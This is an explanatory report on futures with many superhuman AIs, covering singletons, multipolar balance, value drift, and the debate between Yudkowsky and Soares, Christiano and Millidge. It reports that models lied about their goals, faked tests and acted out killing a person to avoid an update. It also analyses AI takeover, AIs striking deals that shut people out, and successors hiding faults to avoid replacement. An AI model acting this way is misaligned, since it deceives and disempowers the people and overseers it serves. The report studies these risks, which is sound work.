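# Futures with many superhuman AIs, at once or one after another, and how to judge them

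## What the question is

A superhuman AI is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Such a system would outdo the leading mathematicians, trial lawyers and members of most other professions at their own jobs, so a program that wins only at chess does not qualify. Much of the early writing about superhuman AI pictured a single system that would either serve humanity or rule it. A smaller body of work considers futures with many such systems, either thousands or billions acting side by side or a long line in which each helps to design its replacement. The dispute is over whether people, or the things people care about, would do well in such a future, and whether it would go better or worse than one with a single AI in charge.

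### The terms

These AIs may also be alien, meaning that their goals and ways of thinking came from a process unlike the one that shaped human minds, and may differ from ours in ways that are hard to foresee. A system that learned by predicting text and then by earning reward on tasks, with no body, childhood or kin, could be alien even if it writes fluent English. A superhuman mind need not be alien. For example, a scanned copy of a brilliant person's brain, running a thousand times faster than the original, might outperform everyone alive while keeping that person's goals and ways of thinking.

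An AI is aligned if it pursues what the people it should serve would want on reflection. A hospital AI that keeps the recovery rate high by turning away the sickest patients, rather than by making patients well, is misaligned, even if the managers asked for a high recovery rate.

In a single-ruler world, one agent or unified body makes all the most important decisions, for example if one AI could veto any act of any government. In a multipolar world, several agents have roughly similar power and none can overrule the rest, as was roughly true of the great powers in nineteenth-century Europe.

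The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for a single-ruler world, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. It could even be a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another, provided that the code coordinates behaviour across the whole world. But a world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

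A singleton can also contain many different agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does, and a machine singleton might do little more than enforce a few rules that nobody notices from day to day. The number of AIs therefore doesn't determine whether a world is a singleton or multipolar. A world with a billion AIs is a singleton if they all live under one enforceable constitution, and a world with only three is multipolar if none of them can overrule the others.

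Bostrom argues that any singleton can solve global coordination problems. It can stop an arms race that no participant wants, or a race to colonise space that uses up the resources everyone is competing for. The risk is that its mistakes affect the whole civilisation. When one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, its rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and better ideas arrive from abroad. When a singleton makes the same mistake, no other states exist to provide these remedies. Bostrom thought intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He also thought that good enough surveillance and mind control might let one last forever.

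AIs in parallel are many AI systems that exist and act at the same time, such as ten thousand copies of one model each working on its own part of a problem. AIs in succession replace one another, each helping to design the next. A lineage is an AI system together with its copies and the successors descended from it.

Lineages of AI models can change in ways nobody planned. Selection is the process by which AIs that gain more copies or resources become more common, whether or not anyone intends it and even if no model wants to reproduce. For example, if customers keep renewing the model that flatters them, flattering models will become more common. Lo and Zhao (2026) point out in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that the conditions for selection already exist, since lineages of AI models replicate through deployment, vary through training, and compete for computing resources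 and capital.

Value drift occurs when the goals that steer a society or a line of AIs change in a way that the earlier holders of those goals would not have endorsed. For example, an AI is built to protect free speech, but its tenth successor protects only speech that other AIs find useful. Disempowerment is a state in which people survive but no longer decide how the future goes. They can still be comfortable, somewhat like a well-kept horse.

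### Three questions in one

People arguing about the future of AI often treat three questions as one: how many AIs hold power, whether they replace one another, and whether the gap between them and people lasts. They do this because in the best-known story the three answers go together, with one AI that repeatedly improves itself, overtakes everyone, and stays on top. Four invented cases show how easily one answer can change without the others.

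Suppose one AI wins a race among rival projects and shuts the others down. It never builds a successor or alters itself. It also forbids people to enhance their minds, so two thousand years later it is exactly as far above them as on the day it won.

Suppose that the winner does replace itself every ten years, but each successor is a smaller improvement than the last. It places no limits on people, who gain on it through implants and better schooling. After two centuries the AI is still the only ruler, but people have closed the gap, and a human committee can follow and check every decision it makes.

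In another world, a dozen AIs hold power, each with its own power stations and defences. Every year each AI designs a better successor, and the balance among them holds because they all do this. People fall further and further behind, and the treaties that keep the peace are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime.

The last world has a dozen AIs too, but they have agreed to build no successors because each one's successor might not share its goals. People keep improving and eventually deal with the AIs as equals.

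An argument that settles one of the three questions may therefore leave the other two unanswered. For instance, evidence that a dozen AIs would keep one another in balance is not evidence that people could keep up with any of them.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein formalize part of this point with a small model in *The Polarity Problem*. In the model, a first AI wants to disable a second before the second can defend itself. Let T be the time each AI needs, after it comes into existence, to become free to act and capable of attack or defence. Let A be the time needed to prepare and carry out an attack, D the time needed to mount a defence, and L the lag of the second AI behind the first. The first AI can complete its attack at time T + A, and the second is safe from time L + T + D. A single AI therefore prevails when T + A < L + T + D. T cancels, leaving A < L + D.

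In this model, how long an AI takes to rise, whether a week or a decade, doesn't affect how many AIs remain. Lag and attack time matter a great deal. If the lag averages 60 units of time, an attack 6 and a defence 3, a single winner is almost certain. If the averages are 15, 30 and 3, with modest spread around them, the probability of a single winner is about 0.3 percent. The result depends on both AIs taking equally long to rise, which may not be true in a real race, and the calculation leaves out people.

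### How the question arose

The worry predates the computer. On 13 June 1863, The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, signed Cellarius. Butler asked what sort of creature would succeed man as master of the earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He argued that machines were improving far faster than animals or plants ever had, and that in time man would be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man.

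Butler thought servitude to machines might be pleasant. People treat their animals kindly because they depend on them, and machines would depend on people to feed them, repair them and build their young. But he observed that machines already helped to make other machines and that people had an interest in taking this further, so the dependence might one day end. He closes the letter by calling for "war to the death" on every machine and remarking that if such a war is impossible, the servitude has already begun. He later developed these ideas in *Erewhon*. He imagined a whole kingdom of machines that breed and compete, which is closer to the subject of this report than what many later writers imagined. Lo and Zhao begin from his conjecture about kindness and ask mathematically when it would hold.

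A century later, the statistician I. J. Good supplied the argument for succession in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966; others usually date it to 1965). The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

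Irving John Good also thought this would probably happen within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotes. He was wrong about the date, but that doesn't undermine his argument. A more serious problem is that the argument gives no reason to think each improvement would be as large as the one before, or that the tenth machine would still have the first one's goals.

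Bostrom returned to the number of AIs in *Superintelligence* (2014), which has a chapter on multipolar scenarios, in which no single agent takes over the world. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 17*, such a world is harder to predict than one controlled by a single agent (a singleton), because one has to know how the agents would interact as well as what each wants. Bostrom works out a case with cheap machine substitutes for human labour, light regulation and secure property. Wages fall to about the price of the substitutes, which may be less than a person needs to live on. Owners of capital take all the income and become very rich, and everyone else depends on charity or redistribution. If each new digital mind also receives a share of some common pool, their population grows until resources run short. This happens quickly, because copying a program takes far less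 time than raising a child. Bostrom also asked whether a singleton might later form out of such a world.

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), a book by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a multipolar future. It assumes that engineers can scan a human brain and run a working copy, an "em", on a fast computer. An employer can then train one em for a job and copy it a million times. Competition drives ems' wages close to subsistence, the economy doubles every few weeks, and most ems are copies that end after a brief task. Biological humans live comfortably on the margins. Ems are recognisably human, yet they reject many values that people today hold dear. Hanson attributes such changes less to moral progress than to adaptation to new conditions. If he is right, competition could change values even among recognisably human minds.

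Hanson expected ems (emulated human brains) to arrive while other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human ability. That order now looks wrong, since trained AI has advanced a long way and nobody has emulated a human brain. But his economic analysis depends mostly on cheap copying and strong competition, and both can apply to trained AI systems.

The first workshop on "post-AGI civilizational equilibria" took place on 14 July 2025 alongside ICML, a large machine-learning conference. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025) lists the organisers as David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave a talk there called "Can goodness compete?" He discussed, among other ideas, the strategy-stealing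 assumption, which is the claim that agents with good values can copy any competitor's strategy, so they have no built-in disadvantage. For example, an honest trading firm can copy a crooked rival's software, but it cannot copy the fraud and stay honest.

After the workshop, Duvenaud hoped more people would notice that there was "basically no plan or positive vision", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. His own *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* describes the best available plan as asking AI what to do and hoping that property rights hold. A second workshop followed in San Diego that December. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* lists a talk by Beren Millidge on when competition leads to values that people would recognise.

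Meanwhile, the question has become practical. Several firms deploy models of nearly equal strength, and AI does a growing share of the work of building new models. Each firm also runs many copies of its models at once. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that about 10,000 of its agents worked simultaneously on one mathematical problem in September 2026.

### Where the views part

Some hold that many superhuman AIs would be no safer than one, because AIs able to bargain with one another could agree on terms that leave people out. Others think that many AIs could check one another, so people would not have to rely entirely on the goals of a single system. Some also worry that competition would erode good values, since an AI that spends effort on helping people has less left for growth than a rival that does not. Still others think that AIs with different values may be worthy successors, so a future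 that humans don't control could still be good, depending on how one measures its worth.

The first two camps disagree mainly about whether many AIs would stay separate or come to act as one. Whether people could ever regain control, or even understand what the AIs were doing, depends on whether any AI can stay smarter than humanity forever. Anyone who relies on building the first AIs well needs those AIs' values to last from one generation to the next. Butler's hope that machines will be kind requires selection to favour AIs that help people, even after those AIs no longer need them.

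## The view that many AIs are no safer than one

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), give the best-known argument that many superhuman AIs would be about as dangerous as one. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), tells the story of a single leading AI called Sable. In the book's online supplement, under *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, they say this choice is partly realistic because AlphaGo and ChatGPT each had almost no rival on release. But they don't think their conclusion depends on there being only one AI. *Why did you pick this setup?* sketches a version with many AIs, in which things go mostly fine until, on an ordinary Tuesday, the AIs become able to shut people out if they act together.

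### From training to a bargain without people

The argument starts with how modern AIs are trained. Engineers set up a way of scoring an AI's behaviour instead of writing down its goals, and an automatic procedure called gradient descent adjusts the billions of numbers inside the network, a little at a time, to improve the score. Many different goals can produce the same good score. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...* gives the example of an AI that learns to paint a barn red. It might have picked up a liking for bright colours, or for the approving look on its owner's face. It paints the barn red either way, so it gets the same score. Its behaviour would differ only later, once it was clever enough to get bright colours or approving looks without a barn.

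Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on a comparison with evolution, which "trained" people to reproduce. Yet few men donate sperm, though a donor could have hundreds of children at almost no cost. In their online poll of more than 1,500 people, about half refused to pay $1 to have a million children carry one of their chromosomes, though they advise readers not to take the poll too seriously. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* explains how such gaps between training and desires arise. The ancestors of squirrels had to survive winter long before any squirrel could understand what winter was, so evolution favoured an urge to bury nuts over a plan for having descendants. On this view, gradient descent takes similar shortcuts. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, seem to have acquired an urge to flatter because their training never separated helping users from getting them to press thumbs-up.

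Another part of the argument is that few goals have room for people in them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that shares every human value except the liking for novelty. It would find the best possible day and repeat it forever. The example illustrates why they call caring about people in the right way a narrow target, though they don't expect this particular mistake, since anyone skilled enough to get that close could probably get the rest right. An AI that behaves well 95 percent of the time today won't necessarily give people even a modest share of a good future.

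*Will AI find us useful to keep around?* argues that most other goals leave people out because happy, healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient means to anything else. For example, a chess program now plays better alone than in a team with a person. An AI that wanted varied advice could design minds that differ from one another more than people do and use less energy. So unless an AI wants flourishing people for their own sake, it will find a better use for the resources they need.

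Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *What if there are lots of different AIs?* that many AIs are no safer than one. If a thousand AIs each care about a slightly different strange thing, then people have failed a thousand times, instead of once, to make an AI care about what they intended.

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs would write laws for their own benefit, though some writers expect laws and mutual checks among AIs to protect people too. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* describes two AIs that agree to leave each other's property alone. Neither has a reason to add that most of the Earth belongs to people, since people couldn't put up much of a fight. Other AIs wouldn't see an AI that robbed people as a thief, just as a farmer's neighbours don't see him as a thief for taking eggs from his hens.

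AIs could also make deals that people can't join. Two AIs might inspect each other's minds for honesty, or jointly oversee the building of a third AI to represent them both. A person invited to help design that third AI couldn't tell whether the design was fair. Even if the law gave people most of the property, Yudkowsky and Soares would expect that law not to last, just as a law putting mice in charge of a human city wouldn't.

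People might still have something to sell to AIs. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* estimates that an ant colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, while light cleaning by people in the United States costs around $35 an hour. Nobody can explain the job to the ants, but people and AIs can talk to each other. The trade might not last, though. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a capable enough AI stops trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. Similarly, the number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived, and the remaining ones are kept because some people like horses.

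Finally, a young AI may promise, even sincerely, to look after people forever. But it will later change itself and build successors, which will act on whatever goals they end up with. The promise will hold only if keeping people happy and free is still the best way for the successors to get what they want. People therefore need at least some of the first AIs to have the right goal, and they need that goal to survive in later generations.

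### One in ten

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that if people knew how to make one AI in ten good, they might get a tenth of the universe by making a great many AIs and hoping that the good ones would strike a deal for them. But they think humanity is "nowhere near" that success rate, because developers grow AIs rather than design them, and caring about people has too complicated a structure for anyone to produce it that way.

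Let p be the chance that any one AI cares about people in the right way, and let n be the number of AIs. If the AIs are independent, meaning that knowing one AI's goals doesn't help you predict another's, the chance that none of them cares about people in the right way is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance for each AI (p) | 1 AI | 10 AIs | 1,000 AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
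| 1 in 10 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

If each AI independently has a one-in-ten chance of success, and one success is enough, ten AIs are far safer than one. If each has only a one-in-a-million chance, a thousand AIs are about a thousand times more likely to produce a success than one, but all of them will almost certainly fail. People would need about 690,000 AIs for an even chance of at least one success.

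Nobody has measured p, and "nowhere near" 10 percent covers a wide range of values. If p is 1 percent, a thousand independent AIs will include ten that care about people on average, and almost certainly at least one. If all the AIs are equally strong, those ten would hold a hundredth of the power, and a hundredth of the universe is still a great deal. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore needs either p to be tiny or the AIs to miss the target together, because a target that is merely hard to hit isn't enough.

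The AIs might well all fail together. Ten thousand copies of one model count as a single draw, because they start with the same goals. Models from different companies learn from much the same text by much the same methods, so a flaw in the methods could affect them all. In the extreme case, a shared method either works for every AI or fails for every AI, and the chance of getting at least one good AI stays at p however many AIs people build. This also changes the concession, because a method with a 10 percent chance of working gives people a 10 percent chance of the whole universe rather than a tenth of it.

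Reality probably lies somewhere in between. Suppose there's a 50 percent chance that today's methods can produce an AI that cares about people at all. If they can, each AI has a 20 percent chance of turning out well, and if they can't, none will. Each AI still has a 10 percent chance overall, but ten AIs give a 45 percent chance of at least one success, instead of the 65 percent they would give if their outcomes were independent. Building more AIs protects people against bad luck with any one of them, but it can't raise the chance of a success above 50 percent, because every AI will fail if the methods can't work.

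### Are the goals really random draws?

A chance as low as one in a million makes most sense if an AI's goals are something like a random draw from all possible goals. *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* makes that claim, pointing out that a large enough network can approximate any algorithm, and that engineers neither control which one it learns nor know how to identify it from the trained network's weights. This is a good reason to be unsure what the goals are, but it doesn't make every goal equally likely, just as a dog breeder who can't say which genes a litter will carry can still be sure of getting puppies.

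A commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI* became more hopeful on the grounds that developers of language models aren't making "a random draw from the space of all possible intelligences". A model that predicts human writing well has to learn a great deal about what people mean by kindness or fairness, so goals built from those ideas should be much more likely than they would be by chance.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree, in *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier...*, that human data makes human ideas more prominent in an AI's thinking. But they compare the improvement to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for the first act of *Hamlet*, with typos forgiven, instead of the complete works of Shakespeare. The odds are vastly better but still astronomically bad. They also argue, in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, that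 an AI can know about kindness without acting on it. Chatbots have reinforced the delusions of people in psychosis, even though the same chatbots will explain, when asked, that doing so is harmful and wrong.

The monkey comparison assumes part of what it's supposed to show. Monkeys fail because they have to get thousands of letters right one at a time, but Yudkowsky and Soares explain in a footnote that an AI may not need to acquire human values that way. In theory, developers could build an AI that wants to do what people mean. They would still have to point it at the right idea of "humanity" and of what people are trying to do, but they wouldn't have to list every human desire. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a pipe dream with today's methods, especially for a company racing its competitors. They may be right, but the difficulty would no longer come from the number of human values.

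The behaviour of actual models gives some evidence, and *If Anyone Builds It* collects cases from 2025. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals and tried to write self-spreading malware, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often faked tests in coding tasks. Anthropic also put ten models from several companies into an invented scenario, and nine of them showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that language models are noisy evidence, because developers train them to sound friendly, and that lessons from them may not carry over to superintelligence.

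These cases count against the idea that developers reliably get the goals they intend, but they don't look like random draws either. You'd expect a system that earns reward when users approve to flatter them, and one that earns reward when tests pass to fake the tests. Human writing is also full of characters who will do anything to stay alive. Since the mistakes have recognisable causes, counting all possible goals is a poor way to estimate p, which could be far higher than one in a million. But models from different companies share many of these causes. Training on human writing and human approval makes each AI less alien, but it also makes the AIs more likely to miss the intended goals together.

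### Would slight care be enough?

An AI might also care mostly about other things and only a little about people. That could be enough, because the universe is very large and people need very little of it.

Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI that doesn't care at all would kill everyone, because it could use the energy in living things and in the sun, and because people who had built one superintelligence might build a rival. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that Soares should quantify this. Christiano guessed that an AI would gain only about a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing people. Most of the loss from sparing them would come from delay, perhaps a month, while the AI kept the Earth livable. Another commenter pointed out that an AI could guard against a rival by assigning several superintelligent guards to every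 living person, which would take few of its resources.

When so small a share of resources is involved, even a faint preference could decide whether an AI lets people live. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano observed that most societies would pay much more than that for all sorts of causes, including helping aliens and treating fictional characters well. He thought an AI might easily have a preference about what happens to the civilisation that made it, although it could prefer that people die. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions nearer to 50 percent than to 99 percent.

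Christiano also thought people might in effect trade for their survival. If people keep control in some possible futures, they could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that spare people. An AI that really had won couldn't be sure it wasn't in such a simulation, so it might spare people too. Soares didn't find arguments of this general kind plausible, and in any case he had meant the post to cover only complete indifference.

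*If Anyone Builds It* answers the slight-care argument more fully. Even if an AI spent a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want", its other preferences would probably distort this one. People who love wild nature might still remove its parasites, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might want to edit them first. The phrase can also mean many things. The AI might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that all animals are people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. Soares similarly told Christiano that he thought it moderately likely an AI would care a tiny bit about something like people, but that if it replaced them with an improved copy, he would count that as killing them.

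The list of bad outcomes shows that slight care can go wrong in many ways, but not how often it would. An AI that had learned from human writing would probably know what people meant, but whether it would want that is as uncertain as the rest of its goals.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a good enough future. Soares did not confidently rule out a small future for humanity, perhaps on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, but he thought this mattered little compared with losing the rest of the universe. A commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families survive than about who controls distant galaxies.

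With many AIs, it is more likely that at least one will be willing to give up resources to keep people alive. If sparing people takes a billionth of all resources, an AI that holds a thousandth of them could do it with a millionth of its own share. But rivalry could make sparing people take far more. Christiano thought that conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI with no rivals loses almost nothing by waiting a few days, but an AI at war with its equals could lose a large part of all resources by waiting that long. It might then strip the Earth for resources even though it would have preferred to spare people. Soares didn't expect long fights of this kind, because he thought a single AI could more easily gain a decisive advantage. If Christiano is right, several AIs that each care slightly about people could be more dangerous than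 one that does.

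## The view that many AIs could check one another

Other writers expect rivalry among AIs to protect people. The AI researcher Beren Millidge made the fullest case for this in his San Diego workshop talk in December 2025, and added to it in a January 2026 essay. He calls the single-ruler future "AI monotheism" and the multipolar one "AI polytheism". If one AI ends up in control, the outcome depends on whether its builders gave it good goals, whereas a mistake in one AI among trillions may matter much less.

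Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively agree. They would rather live among many AIs than depend entirely on one, even if only a tenth of AIs turned out to be aligned.

### Second chances and outnumbered rogues

Millidge argues that a multipolar world allows people to learn from mistakes. People would keep building new AIs, and existing AIs would design successors, so better systems would soon overtake a badly aligned one. He uses language models as an example. Almost nobody working on alignment in 2015 foresaw them, and he thinks those researchers would almost certainly have failed if they'd had to align GPT-4 without ever seeing it or its predecessors. But after a few years of trial and error on earlier models, developers had techniques that worked reasonably well.

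But trial and error works only while people can still replace a faulty system. GPT-4's predecessors couldn't prevent their own replacement. A superhuman AI might hide its faults or help design a successor that shares them, so experience with language models is weaker evidence about later systems than about the next few.

Millidge also thinks that a well-behaved majority of AIs could restrain a few rogues. Most human societies stay fairly safe despite having many criminals and sociopaths, because everyone else keeps such people in check. The same could hold among AIs if attacking isn't much easier than defending. If it is, a single misaligned AI could do immense damage however many good ones surround it. He thinks defenders generally have the advantage in computer security, but suspects that a superintelligence would be very good at breaking in. He is unsure about engineered diseases, where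 only the attacker has to work in secret.

Weaker AIs could together check the strongest one. Suppose ten AIs compete and the leader is twice as strong as each of its rivals. It can beat any one of them, but any three together can beat it. Millidge compares this with multiplayer strategy games, in which the weaker players ally against whoever is about to win. He notes that the effect is stronger in games than it has been in history, because players can talk instantly and mostly care about winning. Such a coalition protects its own members first. It protects people only if some members want to, or if stopping the leader happens to keep people safe.

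According to *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, writers have paid too little attention to the dangers of putting one organisation in charge. Such an organisation would have fewer outsiders testing its systems for deception, and rival states might attack first if they feared it would take over. But the essay accepts that a multipolar world would put dangerous biotechnology and cyberweapons in more hands, and it doesn't claim to settle which world is safer.

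### Plankton, friendship and play

Millidge uses plankton to argue against the common worry that competition among AIs destroys every value that doesn't help its holder to grow. Plankton compete fiercely for what they need in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. If competition always produced one ruthless winner, a single species should have replaced all the others long ago, but the ocean still contains a huge variety of plankton.

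Part of the explanation is frequency-dependent selection, in which how well a type does depends on how common it is. Suppose one kind of plankton grows faster than the rest and fills half the ocean. The viruses and grazers that specialise in attacking it now have an enormous supply of victims, so they multiply and its advantage shrinks. Rare kinds, which have fewer specialised enemies, start to do better. One of them may then become common, until its own enemies catch up. Millidge likens this to a coalition against a would-be ruler, though among plankton it needs no organising. He adds that every organism has limited energy, so a kind that uses more for growth has less for defence and can't be the best at everything.

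Something similar could happen to AIs. If half the world's computers ran one AI, its rivals would gain more from finding its weaknesses than from finding any other AI's. That is a reason to expect many kinds of AI to persist, but not to expect any of them to be kind. Millidge concedes that plankton presumably have no values, so he turns to the example of people.

Human beings also evolved under harsh competition, and they ended up with friendship, fairness and play. Millidge thinks competition produced these traits because they are useful. A group whose members help one another can outcompete individuals who act alone. Friendship leads people to help those whose help they may need later, and anger leads them to punish cheats. Even envy is useful, because it makes people resist anyone who grows too powerful. Play and curiosity lead a learner to try new things and discover what it would otherwise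 miss. Many other mammals have similar drives.

Human societies built on these drives with ideas such as justice, honour and charity, which each generation learns from the one before. Millidge counts liberalism among these ideas, since it lets people with different beliefs work together. He thinks AIs that face the same problems might find similar solutions. Language models already learn such ideas from human writing, which gives them a head start.

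Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, also traces values to evolution, but he emphasises that an organism must keep feeding and repairing itself or it dies, whereas a language model has no such need. Evolution therefore gave organisms preferences that help them survive, such as a dislike of bitter and possibly poisonous berries. Heylighen concludes that a language model has no drive of its own to compete or dominate, although it absorbs human values from text. His argument applies less well to an AI that had to earn its own computing power to keep running, and a world of competing AIs might contain many such AIs.

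The human example is also less reassuring for the weak than for equals. Competition made people friendly towards others who could help or harm them, but it did much less for weaker animals such as chickens, billions of which live among people.

### Six conditions for cooperative values

Millidge lists six conditions under which competition led to cooperation among people, and he acknowledges ways AIs might not meet them.

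Agents can check one another only if they have roughly similar power, so that even the strongest needs allies. The leading AI could pull so far ahead of the rest that it no longer needs any. But people could fall too far behind the AIs to matter as allies long before that happens.

There must also be gains from trade. People want many things at different times, so a farmer with spare wheat and a potter with spare bowls can both gain by trading. An AI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staplers have much less to offer each other, because each wants all the steel. They might still agree to divide it, but they would have few other reasons to cooperate.

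Cooperation also requires a way to police cheats, and people use anger, gossip and courts. If AIs could read one another's thoughts, cheating might be impossible. Millidge thinks such a world would be extremely cooperative but would lose many human values, because people developed them to deal with cheats. He adds that this might be a good thing.

AIs seem most likely to meet the conditions of memory and communication. Agents need to remember who cheated them, and an AI needn't forget an offence after sixty years as a person might. They also need to negotiate, and an AI could send part of its internal state directly to another AI instead of putting a thought into words. But AIs that communicate this well might merge and combine their goals, and then the theory of how separate agents cooperate would no longer apply to them. People would still communicate at the speed of speech. Millidge suggests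 connecting human brains directly to computers so that people can take part, which would require far better implants than exist today.

The last condition is limited computing power. People can't work out the consequences of every possible theft, so they adopt a rule against stealing and come to care about the rule itself. An AI with enough computing power could judge each case separately and steal whenever it would benefit. Millidge thinks such AIs might still cooperate, perhaps forever if the right moment to cheat never came, but they wouldn't have values in the moral philosopher's sense.

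For people who depend on an AI, cooperation based on self-interest is a poor substitute for care. Suppose a friend and a salesman both visit you in hospital, the salesman because you might sign a contract. They behave alike until you lose your money, and then only the friend comes back. An AI that cooperates by rule of thumb isn't much safer than one that calculates case by case, because it could drop the rule, just as people routinely drop a habit once they notice it no longer serves them. An AI that wants people to do well for their own sake would have a reason to keep helping them after they had nothing left to offer.

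### When the threat of retaliation works

The repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, lets us calculate when self-interested players will keep cooperating. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or cheat. The table shows your payoff.

| | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You cheat | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, each player gets more by cheating, whatever the other does. Two self-interested players therefore both cheat and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each.

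Now suppose they play again and again. Each cooperates until the other cheats, and then cheats forever. Let w be the weight that a player gives to the next round compared with this one. A weight of 0.5 could mean that the player values a payoff half as much if it comes one round later, or that there is a 50 percent chance of another round. Cooperating forever is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − w). A player who cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation is at least as good as cheating when

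3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least 0.5. If w is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and cheating 14. If w is 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4.

Millidge favours a gentler strategy called forgiving tit-for-tat. In ordinary tit-for-tat, a player starts by cooperating and then copies whatever the other did last. Someone who cheats once and then returns to cooperating gains 2 in that round and loses 3 in the next, so w, the weight a player gives to the next round, has to be at least two-thirds to deter cheating. Forgiving some offences raises this threshold, but it keeps a single misunderstanding from causing endless retaliation. Long-lived AIs might give the future a weight close to 1, which is one reason Millidge thinks they could cooperate better than people do.

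All this assumes that the victim can retaliate. Suppose an AI cheats people and then gets a payoff of v in every later round. The AI does at least as well by cooperating only if 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + vw, or w ≥ 2/(5 − v) when v is less than 5.

| What people can do after the AI cheats | AI's payoff in later rounds (v) | Weight on the future needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave, so that it gets nothing more | 0 | 0.4 |
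| Cheat it in return | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cause it smaller losses | 2 | 0.67 |
| Nothing | 5 | No weight is enough |

Once v reaches 3, the AI loses nothing in later rounds by having cheated, so no weight below 1 on those rounds is enough to make it cooperate. If people can neither punish it nor leave, it gets 5 in every round by cheating and only 3 by cooperating, so making it more patient doesn't help. A tenant with a bad landlord can withhold the rent or move out, but a horse with a bad owner has no such options. Humanity could end up like the horse if AIs no longer need human labour and control the land and power stations that people depend on. The AIs could still cooperate with one another, because they could still retaliate. People would need some of those AIs to punish others on their behalf.

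### Law and coalitions

Law is one way that AIs could check one another. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson argues that people should care less about what AIs want than about whether they share a good law with them. He asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. Most would look for a place where they could prosper without much fear of robbery or murder, rather than study surveys of its inhabitants' values. He compares AIs that are not vastly more capable than people to immigrants, whom people should want to be productive and law-abiding. Once AIs are far more capable, the choice is more like picking a country to retire to. People would have few skills to sell but could live well on their savings, as long as the AIs respected their property.

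Hanson therefore wants AIs to follow the same laws with people as with one another. An AI that helped to cancel human savings would then weaken the rules that protect its own property. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers, he also recommends putting less emphasis on the distinction between "them" and "us". He wants courts to enforce retirement and bequest contracts strictly, so that older generations can save for later and pay younger ones to keep old loyalties.

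AIs might still leave people out of their law, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Hanson himself says that people don't like wild animals much, because the animals don't keep the peace and are hard to work with. AIs might come to see people the same way.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes law as a promise by everyone in a very large group to side with the victim whenever a stronger party tries to dominate a weaker one. The promise protects the weak for as long as a majority, weighted by power, keeps it. A majority of people could take a minority's property today, but this rarely happens, perhaps in part because most people belong to some minority and fear that their own group could be next. The line between people and AIs is sharper than the lines among people, so AIs could rob people without making one another feel unsafe. That is a good reason to blur the line, as Hanson suggests,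 for instance with companies that people and AIs own together.

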